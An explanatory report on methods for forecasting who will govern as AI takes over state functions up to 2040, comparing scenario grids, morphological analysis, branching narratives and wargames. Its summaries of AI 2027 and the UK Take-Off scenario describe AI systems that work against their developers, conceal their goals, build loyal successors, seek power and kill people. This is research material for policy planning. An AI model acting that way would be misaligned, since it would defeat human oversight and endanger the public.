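# Forecasting AI governance to 2040: democratised control or permanent algorithmic rule

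## What is being forecast, and how to tell the outcomes apart

Forecasting AI governance from 2025 to 2040 means estimating who will hold political power as AI systems take over more of the work of governing, and whether the public will still be able to remove whoever holds it. The two most discussed outcomes are that people keep control of powerful AI through elections, courts and legislatures, or that a small group or the AI systems themselves govern permanently. Many possible results lie between these extremes.

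Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. Superintelligence would be AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are publicly available.

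The year 2040 features in discussions of AI partly because of one scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it in July 2026 as a call to slow everything down. The research centre Imagining the Digital Future has also collected experts' predictions for 2040.

The choice of 2040 is more a matter of convenience than principle. A survey of AI researchers, cited in *Extreme power concentration* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put even odds on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, thinks the trends point to superintelligence within a few years, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. If he is right and nobody slows AI development, the resulting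 political order will have had years to settle by 2040. If the survey is right, the machines that matter most may not exist by then. Any forecast for 2040 therefore involves guessing both how fast AI will develop and what people will do with it.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of how one possible future could come about, with no claim that it will. A forecast gives the probability that a defined outcome will occur by a given date. People frequently confuse the two, often because a scenario has a year in its title.

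AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". It considers the plan plausible enough to aim for, which is a much weaker claim than calling it likely. The Brussels think tank CFG built five scenarios by varying whether automated research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. CFG uses them to explore how assumptions about progress and concentration lead to different policy problems, and the scenarios provide no basis for giving each of the ten endings a 10 per cent chance.

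Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less probable. A story of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier steps have happened, comes true about 11 per cent of the time. A forecast can be much broader than such a story, but it must define its outcome clearly enough that two people who agree on little else would agree, when the date comes, on whether it had happened. "Permanent algorithmic rule" is not yet defined that clearly.

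### Algorithmic rule

The sociologist A. Aneesh used "algocracy" for an organisation in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do, as prices do in a market and rules do in a bureaucracy. In *The threat of algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) applies the term to political legitimacy. He uses it neutrally for governance systems in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions and help to process and communicate it, shaping how people inside the system deal with one another and with everyone it affects. He sets aside the case of machines that seize a government and run it for themselves.

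An algocratic office can leave its staff a lot of work or none. Danaher borrows a scale from the debate on military drones and applies it to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the algorithm picks audit targets only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it constantly reviews the records and issues recommendations, or even court summonses, which officials may decline to carry out. With humans out of the loop, the algorithm does everything.

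Danaher worries that a government can lose control of its decisions without noticing. Officials adopt an algorithm because it is faster and more accurate, and it may also be fairer if its builders keep human prejudice out of it. Over time, new programs are built on top of old ones, trade secrets and state secrets hide parts of the system, and machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote. Someone still signs the decisions but can no longer second-guess them. Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts goods on whatever shelf has room. This stores goods efficiently, but the staff cannot find them without the algorithm. He argues that legitimate public decisions require human participation and comprehension, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

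Anyone who judges a government purely by its results can accept all of this about opacity without being troubled by it. Danaher rejects that view, but he thinks refusing algorithmic help also has drawbacks. An understaffed revenue service that refuses it may collect less of the money that public services need.

Algocracy in his sense is too broad for a forecast, though, because parts of government already fit the definition. Algorithmic rule is a narrower term for government in which AI systems make or enforce most public decisions, either for the people who control them or for no one. A democracy that automates its tax office has an algocratic tax office, but it remains a democracy as long as voters can replace the people who set the software's goals.

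Algorithmic rule could take three forms. In the first, a few people would rule through AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that did those jobs would remove that need. Danaher considers the objection that a human elite controls every algorithm, so the algorithm itself is not the real threat. He replies that even the designers of some systems may not understand them, and that handing authority to a technical elite would not be reassuring anyway.

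AI systems could also rule for themselves, if alignment fails and systems with aims that nobody chose gain control of the state. Danaher leaves out this case.

Officials could also delegate decisions to AI, one sensible step at a time, until no person effectively decides. This could happen without a coup or an AI system that seeks power. Who can overrule or dismiss a system is a better guide to how far this has gone than the system's title. Albania, for example, has given an AI system the rank of minister.

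Real cases would blur these lines. 80,000 Hours sees no clean distinction between power concentrating in human hands and in AI systems, and expects many scenarios to involve both. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, arranges the possibilities along two spectra, one running from power held by humans to power held by AIs, and the other from power that someone sought to power that accumulated without a plan. The notes also distinguish a concentration of power from a shift of power, in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. Voters may find many competing AI systems as hard to remove from power as a single one.

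### Democratised governance

Under democratised AI governance, the public has the final say, through institutions it can replace, over the building and use of powerful AI.

Writers on AI often use "democratise" in a different sense, to mean giving many people access to the technology. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, describes open-sourcing models as a way to democratise access, with the drawback that users can remove the safeguards by further training. CFG says open-weight models prevent power concentration, provided society builds strong defences against misuse. Wide access may well help the public keep the final say, but either can exist without the other.

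Public access to AI and public control over it can occur separately. In the 80,000 Hours profile's fictional scenario, which runs from 2029 to 2035, nearly everyone has access to a personal AI adviser, but a handful of executives make the decisions. The advisers are mostly weaker versions of two leading companies' models, and when people ask about a merger between those companies, they argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. By contrast, a parliament could confine the most dangerous models to a few licensed laboratories, under a regulator whom voters can remove. The public would then have the final say over those models even though hardly anyone had access to them.

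Holding elections does not prove that the public has the final say either. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought who wrote that profile, described another possible future in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, people go along because they are getting rich, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. The votes are real, but they do not affect those decisions. The public has the final say only if its choice prevails when powerful people want something else.

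### Six possible outcomes

The outcomes differ in who has the final say and whether anyone can still reverse the arrangement. The final say belongs to whoever's decision prevails through ordinary procedures. An arrangement is reversible if it can be undone through those procedures or by other means, such as a strike, mutiny or invasion. For example, if a general strike could bring a dictator down, the dictator has the final say but the arrangement is reversible.

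| Who has the final say | Reversible | Not reversible |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Democratic control that later voters can revise | A democratic settlement that no later majority can change |
| A few people | Authoritarian rule that could still fall | Permanent rule by a few |
| AI systems | Government by AI that people could take back | Permanent rule by AI |

The usual contrast between democratised control and permanent algorithmic rule covers three of the six cells: revisable democratic control, permanent rule by a few, and permanent rule by AI. It leaves out permanent democratic control and revisable rule by a few or by AI, which might also happen.

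Authoritarian rule that could still fall is so familiar that forecasters can easily overlook it. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. An autocrat who uses AI for surveillance and clerical work may gain far more control and still depend on officers who could turn against him. A forecaster who counts him as a permanent algorithmic ruler will overstate the risk of lock-in. Some autocracies will use too little AI to count as algorithmic rule, so forecasters using the row for a few people also need to check how much of the governing is done by AI.

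Under reversible government by AI, ministries could not function for a week without their AI systems but could, with effort, rebuild a human civil service in a few years. A deliberate handover of authority to AI would start in this cell if people kept a working way to end it.

The unchangeable democratic settlement is only partly good news. Suppose voters adopt a charter for AI and set AI systems to enforce it against everyone, including the voters themselves. This is more plausible if, as 80,000 Hours suggests in its profile, AI makes it possible for states to bind themselves permanently. 80,000 Hours also asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. It raises that danger about small ruling groups, but the danger also applies to majorities, since they have blind spots too.

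The cells are not ranked by how comfortably people live. People under the permanent rule of a few might have great material abundance, if their rulers allowed it. The cells also do not record how a country reached its position. The *Sense-making* notes cover this by distinguishing power that someone sought from power that accumulated unplanned.

The grid classifies one country at a time. Countries may well fall in different cells in 2040, so a forecast about "the world" has to specify which countries, or what share of humanity, must be in a cell for that outcome to count.

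### What a judge could check in 2040

Lock-in is a state of affairs that the people living under it have no realistic way to change, and this report uses "permanent" in that sense. Nobody will be able to tell in 2040 whether a regime is permanent. One that begins in 2035 will be only five years old, and it could still collapse in its sixth year even if the first five were quiet. In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years, but it opened that November.

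A judge can, however, check whether the means of removing those in power still work. *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, from the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, lists ways authoritarian institutions can end: leaders age and die, foreign powers intervene, and citizens rebel. 80,000 Hours explains how each might stop working. If machines do all the work and fighting, strikers have nothing to withhold and rebels have no force to use. AI systems could go on pursuing a dead ruler's values. A single world power would have no outside enemies. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs add the loss of the ruling coalition, meaning the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who can depose a leader because he depends on them. They also add a society's inability to do without its AI systems.

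| Means of change | Question for a judge in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Election | Has a government lost a vote since AI took over most administration, and did it leave office? |
| Court | Have officials and AI systems obeyed a ruling that the rulers opposed? |
| Strike | Would ports, power stations or data centres stop if their staff walked out? |
| Mutiny or palace coup | Do the rulers still need human officers and officials who could refuse an order? |
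| Uprising | Would a crowd face people, who might change sides, or machines? |
| Foreign power | Is any rival state strong enough to force a change? |
| Succession | When the ruler dies, will living people choose what comes next? |
| Shutdown | Could people turn the AI systems off and keep food, power and payments going? |

Under a sensible scoring rule, an arrangement counts as irreversible only if all of these routes have closed. A looser rule would make every strong dictatorship look permanent. Where there is no ruler to remove, as under an unchangeable democratic charter, the test is whether a later majority could use any of these routes to change the rules.

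One weakness of the checklist is that several of its questions concern things that may never have happened. If nobody has gone on strike for ten years, the cause may be contentment, fear, or the knowledge that a strike would be useless, so judges should give most weight to routes that someone has tried and mark the rest as untested. Formal powers can also mislead, because an official with an override button has little control if, like Danaher's human on the loop, he cannot understand what he would be overriding. Finally, the list can only contain routes that people have thought of, so a regime that fails every test in 2040 might still fall in 2060 by a route that isn't on it.

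If a forecaster gives each of the eight routes a 30 per cent chance of closing and multiplies, the chance that all eight close is about one in 15,000. That figure is far too low if the routes tend to close together, and the *Sense-making* notes suggest why they might. The notes divide the checks on power into formal ones such as law and elections, hard ones such as the spread of money and military force among many actors, and soft ones such as access to information, and observe that eroding one makes it much easier to erode the others.

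### Published definitions of extreme power concentration

Much of the writing on this subject concerns permanent rule by a few, under the name "extreme power concentration". Not all writers define the term the same way.

Stead and Hobbs's definition requires that AI let a single actor or small group gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people in a way that becomes structurally entrenched". A case must meet every part of the definition, so a company that amassed a vast fortune from AI without disempowering anyone would not count, and neither would a tyranny that its subjects could still overturn. Longview Philanthropy uses a shorter definition, in which a small group gains "durable control over the lives of everyone else".

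The 80,000 Hours profile defines the outcome as one in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. Seizing a single government would not be enough, because no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all of those decisions. The profile says such an order would probably be hard to reverse, whereas Stead and Hobbs make this part of their definition. Hadshar's forum post announcing the profile, *New 80k problem profile*, describes "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else" and sets no condition on how long it lasts. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, summarises the danger as a small elite's de facto control over global political and economic decisions.

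Two forecasters with identical beliefs about the future could publish quite different probabilities of "extreme power concentration" if they used different definitions. A junta that used AI to hold one mid-sized country forever would not qualify under the 80,000 Hours or Longview definitions, and probably not under Stead and Hobbs's, since the extreme risk they have in mind is global. Its subjects would still be living under permanent algorithmic rule. A clique that ran the world's affairs in 2040 but could still fall to a mutiny would fit Qureshi's summary but fail Stead and Hobbs's test of entrenchment. Rule by AI systems widens the gap between forecasts, because 80,000 Hours deliberately limits its profile to power in human hands, so a probability for its outcome leaves out the whole bottom row of the grid.

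### Three invented governments

Country A holds elections on schedule in 2040, and its citizens receive a generous income from AI. Twelve people, some in office and some in business, set the aims of the AI systems that run the ministries. In 2037 an opposition party won an election on a promise to replace those twelve, but the ministries carried on as before. In 2039 engineers at the data centres walked out for nine days and won two seats in the group that sets the aims. A few people have the final say despite the elections, so the rule is authoritarian. It is reversible because, as the strike shows, others can still force a change. It is also algorithmic rule, because AI does most of the governing.

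In Country B, Parliament handed benefits, procurement, sentencing and most of the budget to AI systems over a decade, and ministers have signed every recommendation for six years. When a court suspended the benefits system, payments continued unchanged because no official knew how to carry out the order. The AI systems now have the final say, though nobody seized power or intended this outcome. People could still take back control, though it would mean a miserable year or two, because retired civil servants remember how the old offices worked and the army, which is mostly human, could cut off electricity to the data centres.

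Country C is harder to classify. Its voters adopted a charter in 2034 that divides AI income equally and bars anyone from using AI to take power. AI systems enforce the charter and refuse every instruction to amend it. Elected governments decide everything else, and they change hands regularly. In 2039, 72 per cent of voters backed an amendment on how to divide the income, but the systems did not apply it. Nobody inside or outside the country has any realistic way to make them do so. This looks like the democratic settlement that no one can change. A critic could reply that software which overrules 72 per cent of the electorate is the ruler, and that Country C belongs in the bottom row. Which classification is right depends on how much the charter covers. If it fixes a few basic rules and leaves the rest to elections, the public still governs within limits that an earlier public set. The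 critic would be right if the charter also settled taxes, schooling and foreign policy, because elections would then decide almost nothing.

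## Choosing a scenario method

Forecasters can't give a probability to an outcome they haven't thought of, so they use scenario methods to think of more outcomes. These methods start from drivers, which are factors that strongly affect which outcome occurs. A driver that is both highly important and hard to predict is called a critical uncertainty. People who write about the future of AI mostly use four methods: crossing two critical uncertainties to get four stories, sifting through the combinations of a longer list of drivers, writing a branching narrative, and having a group play through a crisis.

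*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post about work at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that because AI experts and forecasters both have trouble predicting AI, anyone choosing a strategy should also test it against several plausible futures.

As Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi explain in *Polyscene* (2026), planners want each scenario to be plausible, be internally consistent, be relevant to the decision, and challenge what the organisation expects. They also want the scenarios in a set to differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case.

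### Two axes, four stories

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s. Its planners wrote scenarios that ranged from oil producers restricting supply to no crisis at all, as Pierre Wack described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. When the embargo came in October 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through such a disruption.

Most workshops today use a simpler version. The group lists drivers, picks the two it considers most uncertain, gives each two values, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Abdelwahed and colleagues retell the Shell case as a grid of this kind, with one axis for whether the oil cartel holds together and another for whether the Middle East goes to war. They simplified Shell's own scenarios, which dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply and fell into two families.

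A November 2023 essay on 2040, published by Imagining the Digital Future with more than 150 others, shows how much a scenario can draw from two questions. The first is whether people can see the part AI plays in their lives and make choices about it. The second is whether AI can recognise and refuse an instruction that would break the law or violate human rights.

| | AI can refuse | AI does as it is told |
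|---|---|---|
| People can see and choose | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| People cannot | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

The essayist considers "Careful Choices" the healthiest of these worlds and finds "And Then It Got Worse" depressingly close to the 2020s. "Angel on the King's Shoulder" is a benevolent dictatorship in which leaders use AI as an ethical guide or monitor and the public has little say. The idea of an AI that refuses orders comes from American military training, which teaches service members to recognise and reject illegal ones. The essayist doubts that developers would build in such refusal without legal pressure, and thinks that pressure would probably come only after some awful event that a refusal could have prevented.

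If machines replace soldiers, someone has to decide in advance which orders they will reject, and that decision directly affects whether a mutiny could still remove a ruler in 2040. But the grid leaves out who writes the law. If a regime can legalise whatever it wants, a law-abiding AI would have no grounds to refuse its orders.

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at the think tank RAND expand the grid to eight cells. They cross the number of actors developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) with four geopolitical outcomes. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can. They drafted the scenarios from existing writing, tested them in 26 interviews, and revised them. They chose scenarios for their impact and included unlikely ones.

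| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues follow each story with a list of what would have to be true for it to happen, and these lists are the most useful part. The democratic coalition, for example, needs America to keep its lead in research, its allies to help keep advanced chips from rivals, and AGI to stay controllable. It also needs a technical lead to be worth having, which they concede is unclear because a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits. Forecasters can monitor these assumptions using signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that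 would shift belief towards one scenario.

Pavel and colleagues also concede that their axes are not fully independent. If training gets cheaper, more actors can build AGI, and it becomes harder for any one country to dominate. Another problem is that the columns describe outcomes, so the grid lists futures worth considering but leaves it to the stories to explain why the world would land in one column rather than another. The columns also sort futures by which country wins, so The New '90s would occupy the same cell whether American voters or a dozen American executives controlled the technology.

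Building scenarios on two axes helps a group discuss the same few futures, and the four resulting stories are easy to remember. The method fails when a third driver matters as much as the chosen two, and a forecast of who will govern has at least four equally important drivers.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more drivers. The analyst lists a few possible values for each driver, checks whether each pair of values could be true at once, and discards any combination that contains an impossible pair. The remaining combinations are futures without contradictions, and the analyst writes up a handful that differ as much as possible.

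Checking values for compatibility in pairs saves a lot of effort when the list is long. Six drivers with five values each produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. However, three values can be compatible two at a time and still make no sense together.

Britain's government has used the method twice for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which dates from 2023 but came out in April 2025, drew on more than 70 experts. They settled on five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how states behave towards one another. Two extremes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. The team checked every extreme against every other and discarded the incoherent combinations, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

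The vote deserves more attention than the arithmetic because it removed eight futures that had passed the consistency test. Experts found them less interesting than the others. Although that is a sensible reason to leave them out of training material, it is a poor basis for deciding what might happen.

The June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six uncertainties because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, relative to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than today's. The 15,625 possible combinations are far too many to write up, so the team used research and expert judgement to narrow them to five.

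| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, investors take losses, and AI has less effect than people feared. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but open-weight models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, Chinese systems become standard outside America and Europe, and criminals and rogue AI systems cause serious damage. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved in most decisions and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI of similar ability pushes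 people out of most cognitive work, and two American companies supply the systems that most users rely on. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything. A partnership between the American government and leading companies controls access to it, and the leading system conceals its own goals while running critical infrastructure.

The scores show two gaps in the set of scenarios. The only scenario with a 5 for capability has a 1 for security, so there is no future in which vastly capable AI reliably obeys a small group, which is central to the worry about permanent rule by a few. Transformation Economy comes closest, with secure systems in very few hands, but its AI only matches the average person at most cognitive tasks. The only scenario with a 5 for wide access has a 1 for capability, so the set won't lead its users to consider what happens when everyone has superhuman AI.

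The Government Office for Science also leaves out any response by the UK government, for the good reason that officials can then add a proposed policy to each scenario and see how it performs. The omission matters a great deal for a forecast, because a real government would probably respond to mass unemployment. The office also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, which it places outside the report's scope. Its general findings nevertheless include expectations, such as that a few companies will continue to dominate frontier AI towards 2030. Readers should treat these as the judgements of the people consulted, because the five scenarios are not evidence for them.

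Each scenario ends with an "Outlook to 2040", which the office regards as much less certain than the rest. These outlooks add the most about control and the concentration of power. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, the American government could nationalise its leading AI companies and restrict access to their best systems. Even if the systems stayed secure, people would probably become "increasingly disempowered" as they delegated more key decisions to AI. This is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the state and the economy as AI replaces their labour and judgement.

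In the outlook for Take-Off, wealth flows to whoever controls computing power, energy and capital. A country's prosperity would depend on how much of these it held, and hardly at all on its people's effort or talent. AI systems might take extreme measures to keep or gain power, including persuading powerful people. Even Augmented Growth, the most optimistic of the five scenarios, comes with a warning that the social, physical and legal reasons for keeping people involved may stop applying to more and more jobs.

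Wide access does not prevent the gains from concentrating. In Open Frontier, the outlook with the widest access, the winners are owners of capital and people in jobs close to AI. In Slow Burn, the danger is that a long lull could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. None of the five outlooks mentions elections or courts, so a forecaster of governance has to add them.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used a similar method for the five scenarios it published in July 2025, combining morphological analysis with expert consultation. The scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and include corporate consolidation and geopolitical competition. CFG based its approach partly on Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use. It used the pathways as a reminder to consider AI alongside differences in inequality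 and in how well governments function.

### A small example

A forecaster can do a simple version with pencil and paper. Take four drivers for one country in 2040, each with a yes or no answer:

- AI can do most of the state's work.
- Access to frontier AI is wide.
- Rulers need the public's cooperation.
- Courts and elections work.

That gives 16 combinations. If AI cannot do the state's work, rulers still depend on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, so it looks impossible for them to need nobody's cooperation. Four combinations contain that pair of answers, one for each way of answering the other two questions, so 12 remain.

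| Who does the state's work | Courts and elections | Wide access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, so rulers need them | Work | Democracy in which everyone has good AI tools | Democracy that rents its AI from a few firms |
| People, so rulers need them | Fail | Autocracy whose opponents have good AI too | Autocracy with better surveillance |
| AI could, but rulers still need people | Work | Automated democracy with many centres of power | Automated democracy with a few powerful suppliers |
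| AI could, but rulers still need people | Fail | Automated autocracy facing well-equipped rivals | Automated autocracy that a strike could topple |
| AI, and rulers need nobody | Work | Elections survive because rival groups have AI of their own | Rulers obey judges by choice, or because software binds them |
| AI, and rulers need nobody | Fail | A regime among armed rivals | Rule by a few with nobody left to refuse |

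Striking out a pair is a judgement that others may dispute. For example, a government that a foreign army keeps in office needs little cooperation from its own people and no AI. A forecaster who takes that case seriously should restore the four combinations or define "cooperation" to include the foreign soldiers.

The pair test also lets through a doubtful combination of three conditions: narrow access, working courts and rulers who need nobody. Any two of these can occur together. Courts can work where access is narrow, as they would if parliament licensed a few laboratories. Access can be narrow where rulers need nobody, as under a junta. Courts can work where rulers need nobody if rival groups have AI strong enough to hold the rulers to account. But when all three conditions hold, it is hard to see why the rulers would obey a judge. Self-restraint might explain it, or AI systems built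 to enforce the constitution. Forecasters should keep this combination in the table, because it may be the one in which elections continue while the public's hold on power is weakest, but they should mark it and ask what keeps the courts working.

None of the 12 combinations involves AI systems ruling for themselves, because none of the four questions is about whether AI obeys its operators. Adding that question doubles the list to 24. Abdelwahed and colleagues' software, which generates scenarios automatically from a list of possible events, had the same limit. It correctly included container ships diverting from the Panama Canal but could not show cargo crossing Panama by train, as some did in 2024, because nobody had put a railway in the model.

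Counting combinations does not give probabilities, because the number of combinations depends on which questions the forecaster chose to ask. Rulers need nobody in four of the 12, but that does not make the chance of this outcome one in three. Counting CFG's ten endings does not give probabilities either.

### Branching narratives

A list of combinations describes where the world might end up but not how it gets there. A branching narrative starts from the present, describes events in order, and splits at a branch point, a decision or event after which some outcomes become much more likely and others much less.

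The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its AI research. Chinese spies steal one of the models, and the race between the two countries tightens. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and the news leaks. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

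In one ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the successor wins the government's trust and takes over more of its work, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone because people have become an obstacle. In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and the company builds more transparent, obedient systems. America then has superintelligence controlled by a small committee, and whether that leads to democratic control or to rule by a few depends largely on what the committee does next.

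Because the story gives dates, anyone can check it against events. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that it depicts roughly their mode, the most likely single course of events, and that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. The most likely single course can still be improbable, just as the favourite in a race with twenty runners may well have only a one in five chance of winning.

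*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses a scenario tree with less narrative and more focus on politics. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks the present course will probably lead to human extinction. Their four scenarios describe how governments could respond. The world could build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it. The United States could race to build advanced AI in a national project and impose its control on everyone else. Governments could continue with light regulation. Or states could slow one another's progress by threatening to sabotage it.

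The world can move from one branch to another. Barnett and Scher do not believe light regulation can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. They look for ways to move from it to the off switch or, failing that, to the national project. Mutual sabotage might also lead to an international agreement. A forecaster can use the tree to ask which moves are still available from whichever branch the world is on.

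They also rate each scenario for four dangers, one of which is bad lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate the national project high for lock-in and the other three scenarios medium, including the off switch, which they favour and rate low for every other danger. An institution strong enough to stop AI development anywhere on earth would itself be powerful. The tree is of little use beyond this comparison, because it assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, omits the many ways of failing, and comes from people arguing for one of its branches.

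Branching narratives can also be used to test policy proposals, whether or not anyone believes the story. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The group thinks that many proposals fail this test, and that finding their weak points can improve them.

Suppose a scenario tests a proposal that a human official must approve every decision an AI system makes for the state. In the first year, officials read the files. By the third year, the system produces 900 decisions a day for each official, so they read only the summaries, which the system also writes. A neighbouring ministry with an exemption clears its backlog in a week, and journalists ask why other ministries are so slow. By the sixth year, approval is a formality. The scenario's author must then either add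 something that keeps officials reading the files, such as a cap on cases or random tests with planted errors, or abandon the proposal.

This shows that narrative is useful for finding the step where a plan fails. Its weakness is that the author controls every character and can make generals mutiny to suit the plot. Every step can seem to follow naturally from the last because the same person wrote both.

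### Games with human players

Games take some of that control away from the author. Other people play the generals and ministers, and they may do things the author would never have written.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After" AGI exercises, which are designed to be easy to repeat. Ten to 16 people play senior members of the American National Security Council for two hours, with no preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they debate what to advise the president. A second turn then introduces a new development, usually a bad one. Notetakers record which judgements the advice depended on, and what powers and plans the players wished they had.

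The team ran this scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in game time, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that have started taking over factories.

Players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a fight over Taiwan. If it was terrorists, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do all of these, so some players looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A table of drivers would probably not have shown how much attribution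 mattered, since few people would think to list "who the government believes did it" as a driver.

Other games have produced findings of the same kind. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that recommendations depended on how players defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports patterns that facilitators noticed over four years and 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. Races destabilised the game's world, international cooperation did a lot to reduce catastrophic risks, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments.

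None of this gives a forecaster a usable frequency. If players start a war in 12 games out of 43, the figure reflects the rules, the briefing and the kind of people who agree to play. Smith and colleagues recruited experienced officials, but in one of their four runs nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations in all. More runs help to separate one group's quirks from a real pattern, but they cannot correct a mistaken assumption that every briefing shares.

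RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also has too narrow a range of roles for forecasting who governs. Every player advised the president. Nobody played a judge, a member of Congress, a union leader or the owner of a data centre, and the public appeared only as a reaction the players might need to predict. A game about losing democratic control should include those roles, tell the president's players that AI can now do the work of anyone who refuses an order, and test who can still stop them.

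### Evidence that the exercises help

Scenario exercises are meant to correct overconfidence and tunnel vision, and there is some experimental evidence that they do. Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of business strategy, reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that people who worked through several scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities afterwards. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. But a wider range is a more modest claim, and it may be no closer to the truth. Schoemaker also suggested that the ranges widened because one bias, the persuasiveness of detail, was offsetting another, overconfidence.

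Later evidence is less encouraging. Abdelwahed and colleagues call it mixed, citing Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette's 2023 review of earlier reviews. They add that a workshop group has time for only a few factors and three to five stories, that its members bring their biases, and that it cannot easily repeat the work when the world changes. The first set of British AI scenarios illustrates the last point, since it was published about two years after the exercise.

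Software might fix some of this. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave their software the state of relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and used it to work out which wars could break out within five events. Across the eight outcomes it produced, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those five pairs did fight by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did. This record is less impressive because the researchers built the model in 2026, knowing what had happened. They used data from before 2021 to set its thresholds, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test. Because it was limited to five events, the software also failed to predict that the wars in Ukraine and between Iran and the United States would overlap.

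Shell's success with the oil embargo is weaker evidence for scenario planning than its fame suggests. People retell the story because the crisis happened. To judge the method, one would also need to know how many companies prepared carefully for crises that never happened, or wrote scenarios that all failed to match what did.

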